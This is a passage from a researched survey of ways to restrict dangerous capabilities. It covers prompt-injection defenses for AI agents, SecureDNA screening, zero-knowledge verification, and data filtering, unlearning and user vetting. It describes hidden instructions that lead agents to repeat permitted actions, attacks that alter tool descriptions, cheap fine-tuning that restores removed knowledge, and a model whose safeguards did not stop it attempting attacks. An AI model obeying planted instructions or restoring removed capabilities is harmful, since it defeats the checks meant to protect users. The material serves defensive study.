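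Counting actions over a whole task catches some of what checks on individual actions miss. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that is allowed to restart a service. A hidden instruction could make it restart the service repeatedly, so that the service is never available, even though each restart is permitted. Their system takes limits from the user's request, such as "email only Alice" or "spend at most $200". It also compares the agent's actions with records of similar tasks. It blocks tools that those tasks didn't use, and asks the agent to reconsider if it makes more calls, changes more data or processes more text than 95% of them did.

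On DTap, the hardest of four tests, RATION reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, it reduced the rate to 1.4% or less. Without attacks, the agent's usefulness fell only slightly on DTap, from 80.7% to 80.4%, but it fell from 68.3% to 63.3% on AgentDyn, a test in which agents have to revise their plans as they go. With a simpler defense, in which a model chooses the necessary tools once at the start, 11.2% of attacks on DTap succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of the tasks.

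On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time with no defense and 22.4% of the time when RATION enforced the user's limits on individual actions. Adding the user's limits on totals reduced the rate to 9.1%, and adding the list of permitted tools reduced it to 5.9%. Adding the comparison with past activity reduced it to 1.4%, but the share of tasks that the agent completed while under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%.

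In the telecommunications part of DTap, RATION used a third more tokens than an unprotected agent. Attacks written to defeat RATION succeeded up to 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for standard attacks. Most of these attacks worked by altering the tool descriptions, and restoring the original descriptions reduced their success rate to 1.2%.

Du and colleagues also tested Twin Agent. On AgentDojo without attacks, it completed 51.4% of tasks, compared with 86.0% for an unprotected agent. Hu and colleagues, who designed Twin Agent, had found almost no difference on the same test. The two teams used different models and may have set up the defense differently for most tasks, so it is still uncertain how much usefulness short hints preserve.

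Odersky and colleagues address dangerous combinations more directly by controlling what an agent can do with private data after reading it. Their agent writes short programs in the language Scala instead of calling tools one by one. A program receives private files in a sealed container and can process the contents only with functions that have no access to files, the internet or any other way to send data out. The compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that breaks this rule. An agent can therefore have permission both to read a private file and to use the internet without being able to send the file anywhere. The user can see the results without exposing them to the agent's model.

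Two models each went through 131 trials, which included hidden instructions and direct requests for secrets. With the containers, neither model leaked anything. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. With the containers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks and MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0%.

Writing programs instead of calling tools had little effect on performance. MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 43.3% using ordinary tools, and all three models tested did slightly better on simulated customer service. Someone still has to write the functions for each new kind of task. The guarantee doesn't cover timing or any outside program that the agent may start. If the list of permitted commands includes one that can run other commands, the agent has a full command line again.

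## Screening and inspection systems that return only a verdict

Companies that make custom DNA for laboratories try not to make anything dangerous. They can compare each order with a list of hazards, but anyone who could read the whole list could evade the screening more easily. Laboratories also want to keep their orders private, because an order can reveal unpublished research. SecureDNA, a free screening system that the SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland launched in late 2022, compares orders with the list without revealing either to the other side.

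### Matching an order with a hidden list

A hash function turns any text into a code that is hard to reverse. If SecureDNA stored only the hashes of its hazards, a thief who copied the database could hash as many guesses as they liked on their own computer and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore scrambles the hashes again with a secret key. Several keyservers each hold a share of the key, so no single server can do the scrambling, and the thief can't test a guess without using the keyservers.

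| Party | What it holds | What it sees of an order |
|---|---|---|
| Curator | The readable list of hazards | Nothing |
| Keyservers | Shares of the secret key | A disguised version |
| Database | The scrambled list | The scrambled version |
| DNA company | The order | The order and the verdict |

The company needs the keyservers to scramble its order without seeing it, so it uses a technique called blinding. For example, suppose all results are remainders after division by 23, the order's hash is 4 and the secret key is 3. The scrambled order is then the remainder of 4^3 = 64, which is 18.

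The company doesn't know the key, so it picks a random number, say 2, and sends the keyservers 4^2 = 16. They raise 16 to the power of 3 and return the remainder, which is 2. The company then undoes its own squaring, which for the hashes in this example means raising to the sixth power, and 2^6 = 64 again leaves 18. The keyservers received only 16, which could have come from any other hash with a different random number. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody can feasibly recover the key or the order.

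The company sends the scrambled order to the database, which returns a verdict that the order passes, fails, or matches a hazard the customer has permission to use. A laboratory's biosafety officer gives that permission by signing an exemption for particular hazards, and the researcher confirms their identity with a security device. If an order fails because of a publicly known hazard, the company also learns which hazard it matched, so an honest customer can find out why the order failed.

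SecureDNA's developers tested the system on 67 million base pairs (the units of DNA) made by commercial providers in the United States, Europe and China. They investigated every gene it flagged to see whether the alarm was justified, and concluded that it could reliably screen enough DNA to meet worldwide demand. Screening takes little computing power. A Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, handled more than 100 base pairs per second on each processor core.

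### Why the list needs a query limit

Each screening checks a sequence against the hidden list, so an attacker could look for entries by submitting guesses. Because the entries are short, SecureDNA relies partly on limiting how many queries each DNA company can make in 24 hours.

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, examined how well those limits work. They reconstructed the system's message exchanges, partly from its source code, and then used software to find every essentially different way an exchange can go when an attacker controls the network.

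Sherman and colleagues found that identification in SecureDNA worked in only one direction, although they didn't break the cryptography. A DNA company could confirm that it had reached a genuine server, but the servers did not verify who was contacting them. An attacker who had already corrupted part of the system could therefore pose as an honest company and use its query allowance. They consider the risk low, because the attacker would first have to get a company to connect to a corrupted server, and SecureDNA's staff would eventually notice the extra queries. SecureDNA adopted the researchers' replacement protocol in version 1.1.0.

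SecureDNA's team says it relies mainly on monitoring to catch such behavior and can revoke an offender's access. The team also considers the list's secrecy less important than it might seem, because public documents already describe most known hazards. Sherman and colleagues disagree, and point out that a much simpler design would be enough if the list didn't have to be secret. Secrecy matters most for newly discovered hazards that few people know about.

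The scrambling protects the list from somewho steals the database, but not from someone who queries it repeatedly. Only the query limit and the monitoring protect against repeated queries, so a flaw in how queries are counted weakens the list's protection. An AI provider that offers candidate checks has the same vulnerability, however well it guards its model's weights.

Sherman and colleagues also found that nothing tied the database's replies to the requests they answered. Because every "pass" looked the same, an attacker who could swap replies might get approval for an order that should have failed. SecureDNA's software already blocked the type of connection this attack would require. Version 1.1.0 adds an optional mode in which the database signs each reply together with a hash of the query, which also gives the company evidence that it screened the order.

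None of this helps with orders that nobody screens, and Sherman and colleagues found no law or standard that required DNA companies to screen for hazards.

### Pass or fail for a nuclear warhead

When a country agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects it presents are real, since it could hand over fakes and keep the weapons. But the country doesn't want inspectors to learn how its warheads work. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) calls this a paradox, because inspectors must become confident about an object while learning nothing about it.

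The usual proposal is an information barrier. A device measures the object's radiation and compares the result with what a real warhead should produce. It shows only a pass or a fail, perhaps as a green or red light, and does not release the measurement.

The host country may worry that such a device secretly stores measurements for the inspectors to retrieve, while the inspectors may worry that the host has rigged it to show green for anything. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston add that information barriers make inspection equipment much more complicated and so harder to certify. They propose a method in which the equipment never records the secret, so there is much less to hide.

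### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

Their method is based on zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe these as proofs that reveal nothing except that a claim is valid.

Suppose a school claims it can fit its lessons into the morning, midday and afternoon without clashes, but wants to keep the timetable secret. An inspector would ordinarily have to read the timetable to check this, but the school can use a zero-knowledge proof instead. It first shuffles the names of the three time slots at random, so that "morning" might now mean the afternoon. It then writes each lesson's slot on a card and seals each card in its own envelope. The inspector chooses two lessons that must not happen at the same time and opens only their envelopes. If the cards differ, the school shuffles the names again, seals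 new envelopes and lets the inspector choose another pair.

If the school has no valid timetable, at least one pair of cards will fail the test in each round. An inspector who picks one of the 20 pairs at random has at least a 5% chance of finding a bad pair each time, and at least a 99.4% chance of finding one within 100 rounds.

If the school has a valid timetable, the inspector always sees two different slot names in a random order. The proof is zero-knowledge because the inspector could have simulated everything they saw without the school's help, by drawing two names from a hat. The earlier test with two brands of cola has the same property, because a skeptic who hears the right answer already knows which brand they poured.

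A zero-knowledge proof can therefore leak less than a candidate check, even though both end in "pass" or "fail". Someone guessing a lock's combination doesn't know whether a guess will pass, so they learn something from each reply, and this information accumulates. By contrast, the inspector of an honest school knows in advance that the two cards will differ. After a thousand rounds, the inspector is more certain that a timetable exists but has learned nothing about when any lesson takes place.

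### Comparing warheads without recording them

For warheads, an array of detectors takes the place of the sealed envelopes. Neutrons that pass through a warhead leave countable bubbles in the detectors, forming an image of the warhead's interior, much like an X-ray. To keep this image secret, the host loads the array beforehand with the image's negative, out of the inspectors' sight.

Suppose every detector should end up with 5,000 bubbles, the maximum Glaser and Goldston (2015) used in their simulations. If a real warhead would add 1,200 bubbles to one detector, the host preloads it with 3,800. If it would add 2,000 to another, the host preloads 3,000. A real warhead then produces an even image, so the inspectors can't tell from it what was there.

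A dishonest host could produce the same even image by preparing the negative of a fake, so the host must prepare two arrays and provide a reference warhead as well as the object under test. The inspectors then choose at random which array to use on which object. If the host is honest, the arrays are identical and the choice doesn't matter. A host who prepared one array for the reference and another for a fake escapes detection only if the inspectors match them correctly, which they do half the time. Glaser and Goldston put the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

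The method shows only that two objects match, so inspectors need some other reason to believe that the reference is a real warhead. It also protects the host's secrets only when the objects match. If they differ, or if one is badly positioned, the image is uneven and reveals something about the difference.

In computer simulations, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* found that the method could reliably detect when someone had removed material from an object. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) followed with a laboratory experiment, which used neutrons and non-electronic detectors and could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. In 2015, APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* had reported relatively little progress since the original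 paper and little need for the method.

### Google's secret circuits

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to warn people about an attack without explaining how to carry it out. Bitcoin and many other systems rely on elliptic curve cryptography, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports a method estimated to need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. That is almost 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. No such computer exists yet, but replacing the cryptography takes years.

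Babbush and colleagues wanted people to know how little time they might have to prepare, because an outdated estimate could encourage them to wait. But they didn't want to publish the quantum circuits, the sequences of operations that attackers would need. Publishing only the estimate would have required everyone to trust them, so they also published a proof that circuits of the stated size exist.

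Google used software that can prove that a program ran correctly on a hidden input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains this with a program that adds two numbers. A user can prove that the program returned 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case, the hidden input was a circuit for the step of the attack that takes the most computation. The program measured the circuit's size and tested it on 9,024 random inputs, generated from the circuit itself so that Google couldn't choose easy ones. A circuit that failed on even 1% of inputs would have had practically no chance of passing.

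To state exactly what they had proved, Babbush and colleagues had to reveal two general features of their design, although they didn't think either would surprise an expert.

Hiding a solution also makes errors in the program that checks it more serious. Trail of Bits, a security company, exploited errors in Google's program to forge a proof that it had a better circuit than Google's. Google has fixed the errors, which didn't affect its scientific claims. But outsiders couldn't have detected the forgery by inspecting the circuit, because the proof was designed to keep the circuit hidden.

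The secret lasted about two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits of similar size in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). By September, contestants in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), an open competition on the same problem, had gone further. In *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), Long, Pender and colleagues report circuits that need fewer resources than one of Google's two designs, although they caution that differences in how resources are counted prevent a strict comparison.

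### What "it is possible" tells other people

Craig Gidney, who discovered the improvement at Google, had expected the secret to come out quickly. Four months before releasing the proof, his team had published a paper on another quantum algorithm that explained a key technique behind the circuits. According to *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and worked out the secret from them. The two months therefore don't reliably show how long a proof can protect a secret, because much of this one had already been published.

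Gidney nevertheless thinks that publishing such proofs is generally a mistake. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and he suggests that in a field as small as quantum computing, the number working on it could grow a hundredfold. Just knowing that a solution exists can also help them find it. He mentions the mathematician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

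A simple calculation shows when this knowledge helps most:

chance of success = chance that a solution exists × chance of finding it if it exists.

Suppose a team would have a 30% chance of finding a solution within a year if there were one, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that there is. It expects to succeed 3% of the time and will probably work on something else. A credible announcement that a solution exists raises the figure to 30%. If the team had already been 90% sure, the announcement would raise it only from 27% to 30%. An announcement therefore gives away most when the result is most surprising. (This doesn't contradict the rule that one yes/no answer can at most double a user's chance of success, because that rule averages over both possible answers.)

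Google also published the size of its circuits, so competitors knew how large an improvement it had made and could tell when they were still missing something.

Gidney's last objection is that if computers that could run the attack already existed, criminals could learn from a proof whom to threaten for the method. He concludes that researchers should publish openly. His case is strong for results that others could soon reproduce, since secrecy would delay them only briefly. It is weaker when a result is far ahead of everyone else's work and people need the extra months to replace what it breaks. But a zero-knowledge proof still reveals the fact it proves, and the more convincing the proof is, the more that fact helps competitors.

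### A warning with no details

In December 2026, officials disclosed far less than Google had. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers.

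The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse wouldn't name the affected algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The public therefore had to trust the agencies without seeing the method or a proof that one existed.

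The announcement could have referred to very different discoveries. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite suggested that someone might have found an attack that works on ordinary computers, which would be fairly serious. The discovery could also be a more efficient quantum attack or a better way to correct errors in quantum computers. He saw nothing public that made one of these more likely than the others.

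People soon looked for clues in the official advice. The NSA had told operators to remove certain encryption methods and suggested others as a stopgap. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) guessed which methods the discovery affects based on those the NSA still allowed. The guess may well be wrong, because the NSA could have had other reasons for its choices. Still, advice about what to replace leaks information, like a side channel, and officials can't prevent this without making the advice less useful.

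Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to correct bad guesses. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so everyone else has to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs".

A warning without details can be enough when the remedy doesn't depend on them. Postlethwaite notes that all three of his explanations would justify moving to post-quantum cryptography, which governments had already recommended. An organization that can switch all its systems at once doesn't need to know which algorithm is weak, but one that has thousands of old devices and can afford to replace only a tenth of them this year does. An attacker choosing a target would want the same information.

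## Restricted queries compared with removing the capability or vetting the user

To keep thieves from using the lock-opening system, its provider could instead train a new system that never learns to open locks, or it could keep the old one and give complete answers only to people it has checked, such as registered locksmiths. The table compares the three strategies for a system that runs on the provider's own servers.

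| | Restrict the questions | Remove the capability | Vet the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a hostile user gets | Permitted answers, which may add up to a solution | Little, without access to the weights or the missing information | Nothing if rejected, everything if approved |
| What an honest user loses | Solutions and explanations | The capability | Time and privacy, or all access if they lack credentials |
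| If the weights leak | No protection | Protection until someone retrains the model | No protection |
| As time passes | Outside models supply better guesses | General ability makes up for missing knowledge | Outside models catch up with the guarded one |
| Cost to run | Designing questions and counting answers | Filtering data and training again | Checking people and watching for misuse |

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

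Developers can remove a capability by deleting documents about it before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried this with biology chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The software kept every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list, which was over 90% of them. The strictest filter deleted the rest. A gentler one first had a small AI classifier review some of those remaining documents, which took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

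Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on text filtered to remove a subject. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one test of the removed subject. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the subject with 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

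Unlearning is one of those later safeguards. A common method, RMU, trains a finished model further so that text on the unwanted subject scrambles its internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before. This takes much less computing than training a new model, but O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing methods. One method they tested soon stopped working even when they trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, a problem the filtered models did not have. A company that adapted an unlearned model for an innocent purpose could therefore restore the knowledge by accident.

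Deleting whole documents also wastes useful text, such as the rest of a museum history that has one sentence on how the locks work. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead hid individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous capability. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

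The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. It lost a little ability in biology but nothing measurable in more distant subjects. Some filtered models gave fluent but false answers to medical questions, which would have served honest users badly. One described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer and heart disease. Developers can reduce this problem by training the model to decline such questions, and token filtering made that easier. After the same training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one.

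### The price of putting it back

Ten thousand steps of training would not be much of an obstacle for someone who has the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 and conclude that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. That may be too low, because they assume the protection had failed by the end of the test, while O'Brien and colleagues report that it was still holding. But O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little.

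Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein properties. The models became worse at predictions about those proteins, while predictions about other proteins hardly changed. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance, and cost under $80 in computing for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Smaller models needed less computing, so removal might last longer in much larger models.

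Developers may be able to raise the price by training against the unwanted subject as well as leaving it out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents and then used some of them in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. At 1 billion parameters, the counts were:

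- 100,000 tokens after document filtering alone
- 150,000 after document filtering followed by RMU
- 230,000 after token filtering
- 2.09 million after document filtering with the reverse steps.

The advantage over document filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only the length of about twenty novels, or one ten-thousandth of the model's training data.

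These counts are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions. A model can presumably learn a subject's vocabulary and style well before it learns the facts.

Computing power is therefore a weak barrier, and finding the right text may be a stronger one. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless material they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble. The protein models had no such protection, because most of the relevant data is public.

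### Why general skill fills the gap

Filtering works best on facts that appear in only a few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why it succeeds with specialized science but does less to stop a model from producing toxic text, which requires no precise knowledge. Many practical skills draw on more than specialized facts. A model trained without any text on lock-picking may still work out much of the technique from general knowledge of springs, friction and small moving parts.

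Removing material about cyberattacks from the training data only partly reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese AI company Moonshot released in October 2026. Moonshot removed the material because it planned to publish the model's weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material included and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

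Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57 points in one generation, and the cuts removed about a sixth of that gain. They probably didn't remove more because the same skills help with finding flaws and writing software, and Moonshot did not want to remove the model's ability to write software. Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model probably kept any hacking knowledge K3 already had.

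A model can learn from even small amounts of material that filtering leaves behind. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scraps of French in English documents. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on permitted proteins alone closed 63% of the gap between a filtered model and the original unfiltered model on one test, and 33% on another. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

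Users can also supply the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones did. Someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help, so this ability matters more when the passage is hard to understand or when an AI agent can search through thousands of documents.

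### Checking who is asking

Vetting leaves the capability intact for approved users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes four risk levels. It also proposes lighter requirements for people who use a tool through a hosted interface than for those who download it, because a host can monitor use and keep safeguards in place.

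| Risk of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through a hosted interface |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user would confirm an email address or phone number and show a connection to a suitable institution or group. A user who must also give a reason for access might have a video call or show government identification, and point to publications or other evidence of scientific work. If access is tied to a specific project, the provider would look at grant documents or contact one of the user's colleagues who knows the plans.

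These checks favor people at wealthy, established institutions. Carter and Butchello warn that they can shut out researchers at newer or poorer organizations, particularly in the Global South, and several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria. Small teams of developers may also struggle to maintain even simple checks when staff leave. Hosting a model can make access fairer, because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to install it.

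*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes giving research institutions most of the responsibility for vetting users, drawing on the rules that require banks to identify their customers. A researcher's institution would vouch for them, software would screen the AI tool's output, and the tool's host would watch for behavior that doesn't fit the stated purpose. Hosts could share lists of people and institutions that had lost access, so a banned user couldn't simply move to another tool.

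Feldman and colleagues expect vetting to cause little inconvenience, since researchers already seek approval for laboratory work and would need to apply only once. That is true for university scientists, but independent scientists would have to find an institution willing to sponsor them. Feldman and colleagues also accept that checking identity doesn't reveal gradual misuse, so they add monitoring.

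AI companies have also started to restrict which users can access hacking capabilities. OpenAI plans to reserve Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features for a few partners, who can get help with the whole task. This plan is far stricter than NTI's tiers and excludes most people who defend computer systems, such as the technical staff of a small hospital.

### Vetting access to data

If missing data is the main obstacle to restoring a removed capability, controlling access to that data can make the removal last longer. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels by how much it would help an AI system learn dangerous capabilities. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of data, would have no restrictions. The controls would apply only to newly created data, because nobody can withdraw what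 is already public. Governments would lift them for data about a disease causing a serious outbreak.

For the most sensitive levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. The data stays there, and approved users send in their code and receive only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already use one called OpenSAFELY to study patient records. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar researchers from taking the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data out of the environment, because the weights can retain much of what the model learned.

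This arrangement vets users and restricts what they receive. It still gives them much more than a yes/no interface would, since the results might be tables, charts or statistical estimates. Approved researchers can do most of their work without holding a copy of the data, although training a large AI model would require far more computing power than such environments usually have.

### Why verdict-only access is rare

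It is hard to find clear examples of companies that offer a dangerous AI capability only through candidate checks, yes/no questions or comparisons. SecureDNA returns verdicts, but it protects a list of hazards rather than an AI capability. The biological tools that Carter and Butchello describe mostly give complete outputs, with access that depends on who the user is. For instance, Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein shapes, through a hosted interface, and lets academics download the weights. Both groups receive the predicted shape.

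One reason is that honest users often need the solution. A locksmith outside a locked house has no use for a system that only confirms a combination, and a programmer who learns that some software has a flaw still has to find it before fixing it. Scientists may need even more. Carter and Butchello count reproducing results, peer review and improving a tool among the legitimate reasons to see a full model, and a verdict can't support any of these. The bug-fixing agents that received only typed reports had a similar problem and fixed far fewer bugs.

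Verdicts are also hard to trust without reasons. Suppose a system flags every lock that a stranger could open within a minute, but also flags 1% of safe locks. If one lock in 1,000 is unsafe, about ten of every eleven warnings are false. An owner who sees only "yes" has to replace the lock or ignore the warning, without seeing the reasoning that might reveal a mistake, such as a shadow taken for a gap.

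Feldman and colleagues argue that software cannot yet reliably judge whether a biological design is dangerous. They would therefore use its warnings to start a review by a person who knows what the researcher is working on, because the same design might be routine for one project and alarming for another. Such a review depends on knowing who the user is.

Providers may also see little reason to build a restricted interface that will soon be obsolete. They would have to work out, for each capability, which questions help honest users more than hostile ones, whereas one identity check can cover many capabilities.

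### How open-weight models shorten the useful life of a restriction

Restricting queries protects a capability only if people can't get it elsewhere, and open-weight models have been improving quickly at hacking. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, one of the company's tests. Irregular found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable over long tasks than the open-weight models it had tested before.

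K3 scored 32% on another hacking test, ExploitBench, when NIST evaluated it. That put it ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model in this field as of June 2026. K3 was well behind the best closed models. According to TechInformed, it reached the most serious outcome on none of 41 difficult tasks, while the strongest models in the comparison reached it on an average of 20. The evaluators also found that K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

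K3.1 Pro followed K3 within months and scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's test. Moonshot had reduced the new model's hacking ability so that it wouldn't exceed what was already freely available, and reported that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro, at 85.7%. A company that removes a capability from its own model loses some usefulness, but a hostile user can still download a rival's model that has the capability.

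The same applies to restricted queries and vetting, although a delay can still be valuable. If owners replace 10% of the remaining weak locks each month, they will have replaced 47% after six months and 72% after a year. How much a delay helps depends on how fast people make repairs during it, so it matters what each strategy gives the people making them.

Removing the capability gives defenders nothing. The main advantage of vetting during such a period is that approved defenders get the full capability while attackers have to wait. Limiting users to a fixed yes/no question could reach far more people, since every owner could find out whether their lock was weak and replace it if so.

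### Whether vetted users need restricted questions

Wybitul proposes credential checks that would let verified users get specialized answers without interruption while the system logged their queries. It would refuse these users only when a request was clearly harmful.

If such checks work well, also restricting the questions adds little. Suppose 1,000 people apply to use the lock-opening system, ten of them thieves, and vetting rejects nine of the thieves but none of the others. Limiting the approved users to yes/no questions would then deny complete answers to 990 locksmiths to hinder one thief. Most people would probably accept the risk from that thief if he could rob a few houses, but they might not if the system could open every bank vault in the country.

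Vetting can also fail after approval. A thief might steal a locksmith's password, or a locksmith might turn to crime. With full access, either could collect combinations as fast as the system produced them. A query budget, which limits how many answers each account receives, would reduce the damage without much affecting ordinary work, and it wouldn't require a narrow query form. Carter and Butchello similarly suggest extra checks for people who use a tool unusually heavily.

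Restricting queries is more useful than vetting for people who can't pass the vetting. For example, a shopper choosing a bicycle lock has no professional credentials and doesn't need lock combinations. If vetting were the only control, the shopper couldn't use the capability at all.

### Combining the three

Carter and Butchello's tiers already require less vetting for narrower access, such as a hosted interface instead of a download. A provider could extend this to types of query. For example, anyone could be allowed to ask whether a lock is secure, identified users to check a combination they half remember, and only locksmiths with a current job to ask for the combination itself.

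Developers can also combine removal with vetting. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter dangerous knowledge out of its model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. They found that models readily use information supplied to them, which is a weakness of filtering but an advantage here. Maiwald and colleagues describe training that concentrates the sensitive knowledge in a small part of the model. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users.

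Wybitul would use a similar separation to decide when to check credentials. The sensitive knowledge would sit in its own module, and the system would stop and check the user's credentials whenever the model activated that module. The check would thus depend on the model's own activity rather than on a weaker outside filter that might misinterpret its output. Wybitul notes that nobody has yet shown this to work in large language models.

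Removing the capability is harder to combine with restricted queries, because a model that can't open locks usually can't check whether a combination will work. The provider would need a second model for the yes/no page and would have to guard it as carefully as the original. But when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with a number's factors or a timetable, a simple program can do the checking instead.

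Adding safeguards does not guarantee safety. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with a later safeguard that made it harder for models to use supplied information, and the combination withstood several attacks better than either alone. But none of their models withstood an attack that combined further training with a passage containing the answer.

Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Stealing the model's weights would defeat both the query restrictions and the user vetting, because both work only while the model runs on the provider's servers. If the provider had filtered the sensitive knowledge out of the model and stored it in a separate database, the thief would still have to steal that database or find the information elsewhere.
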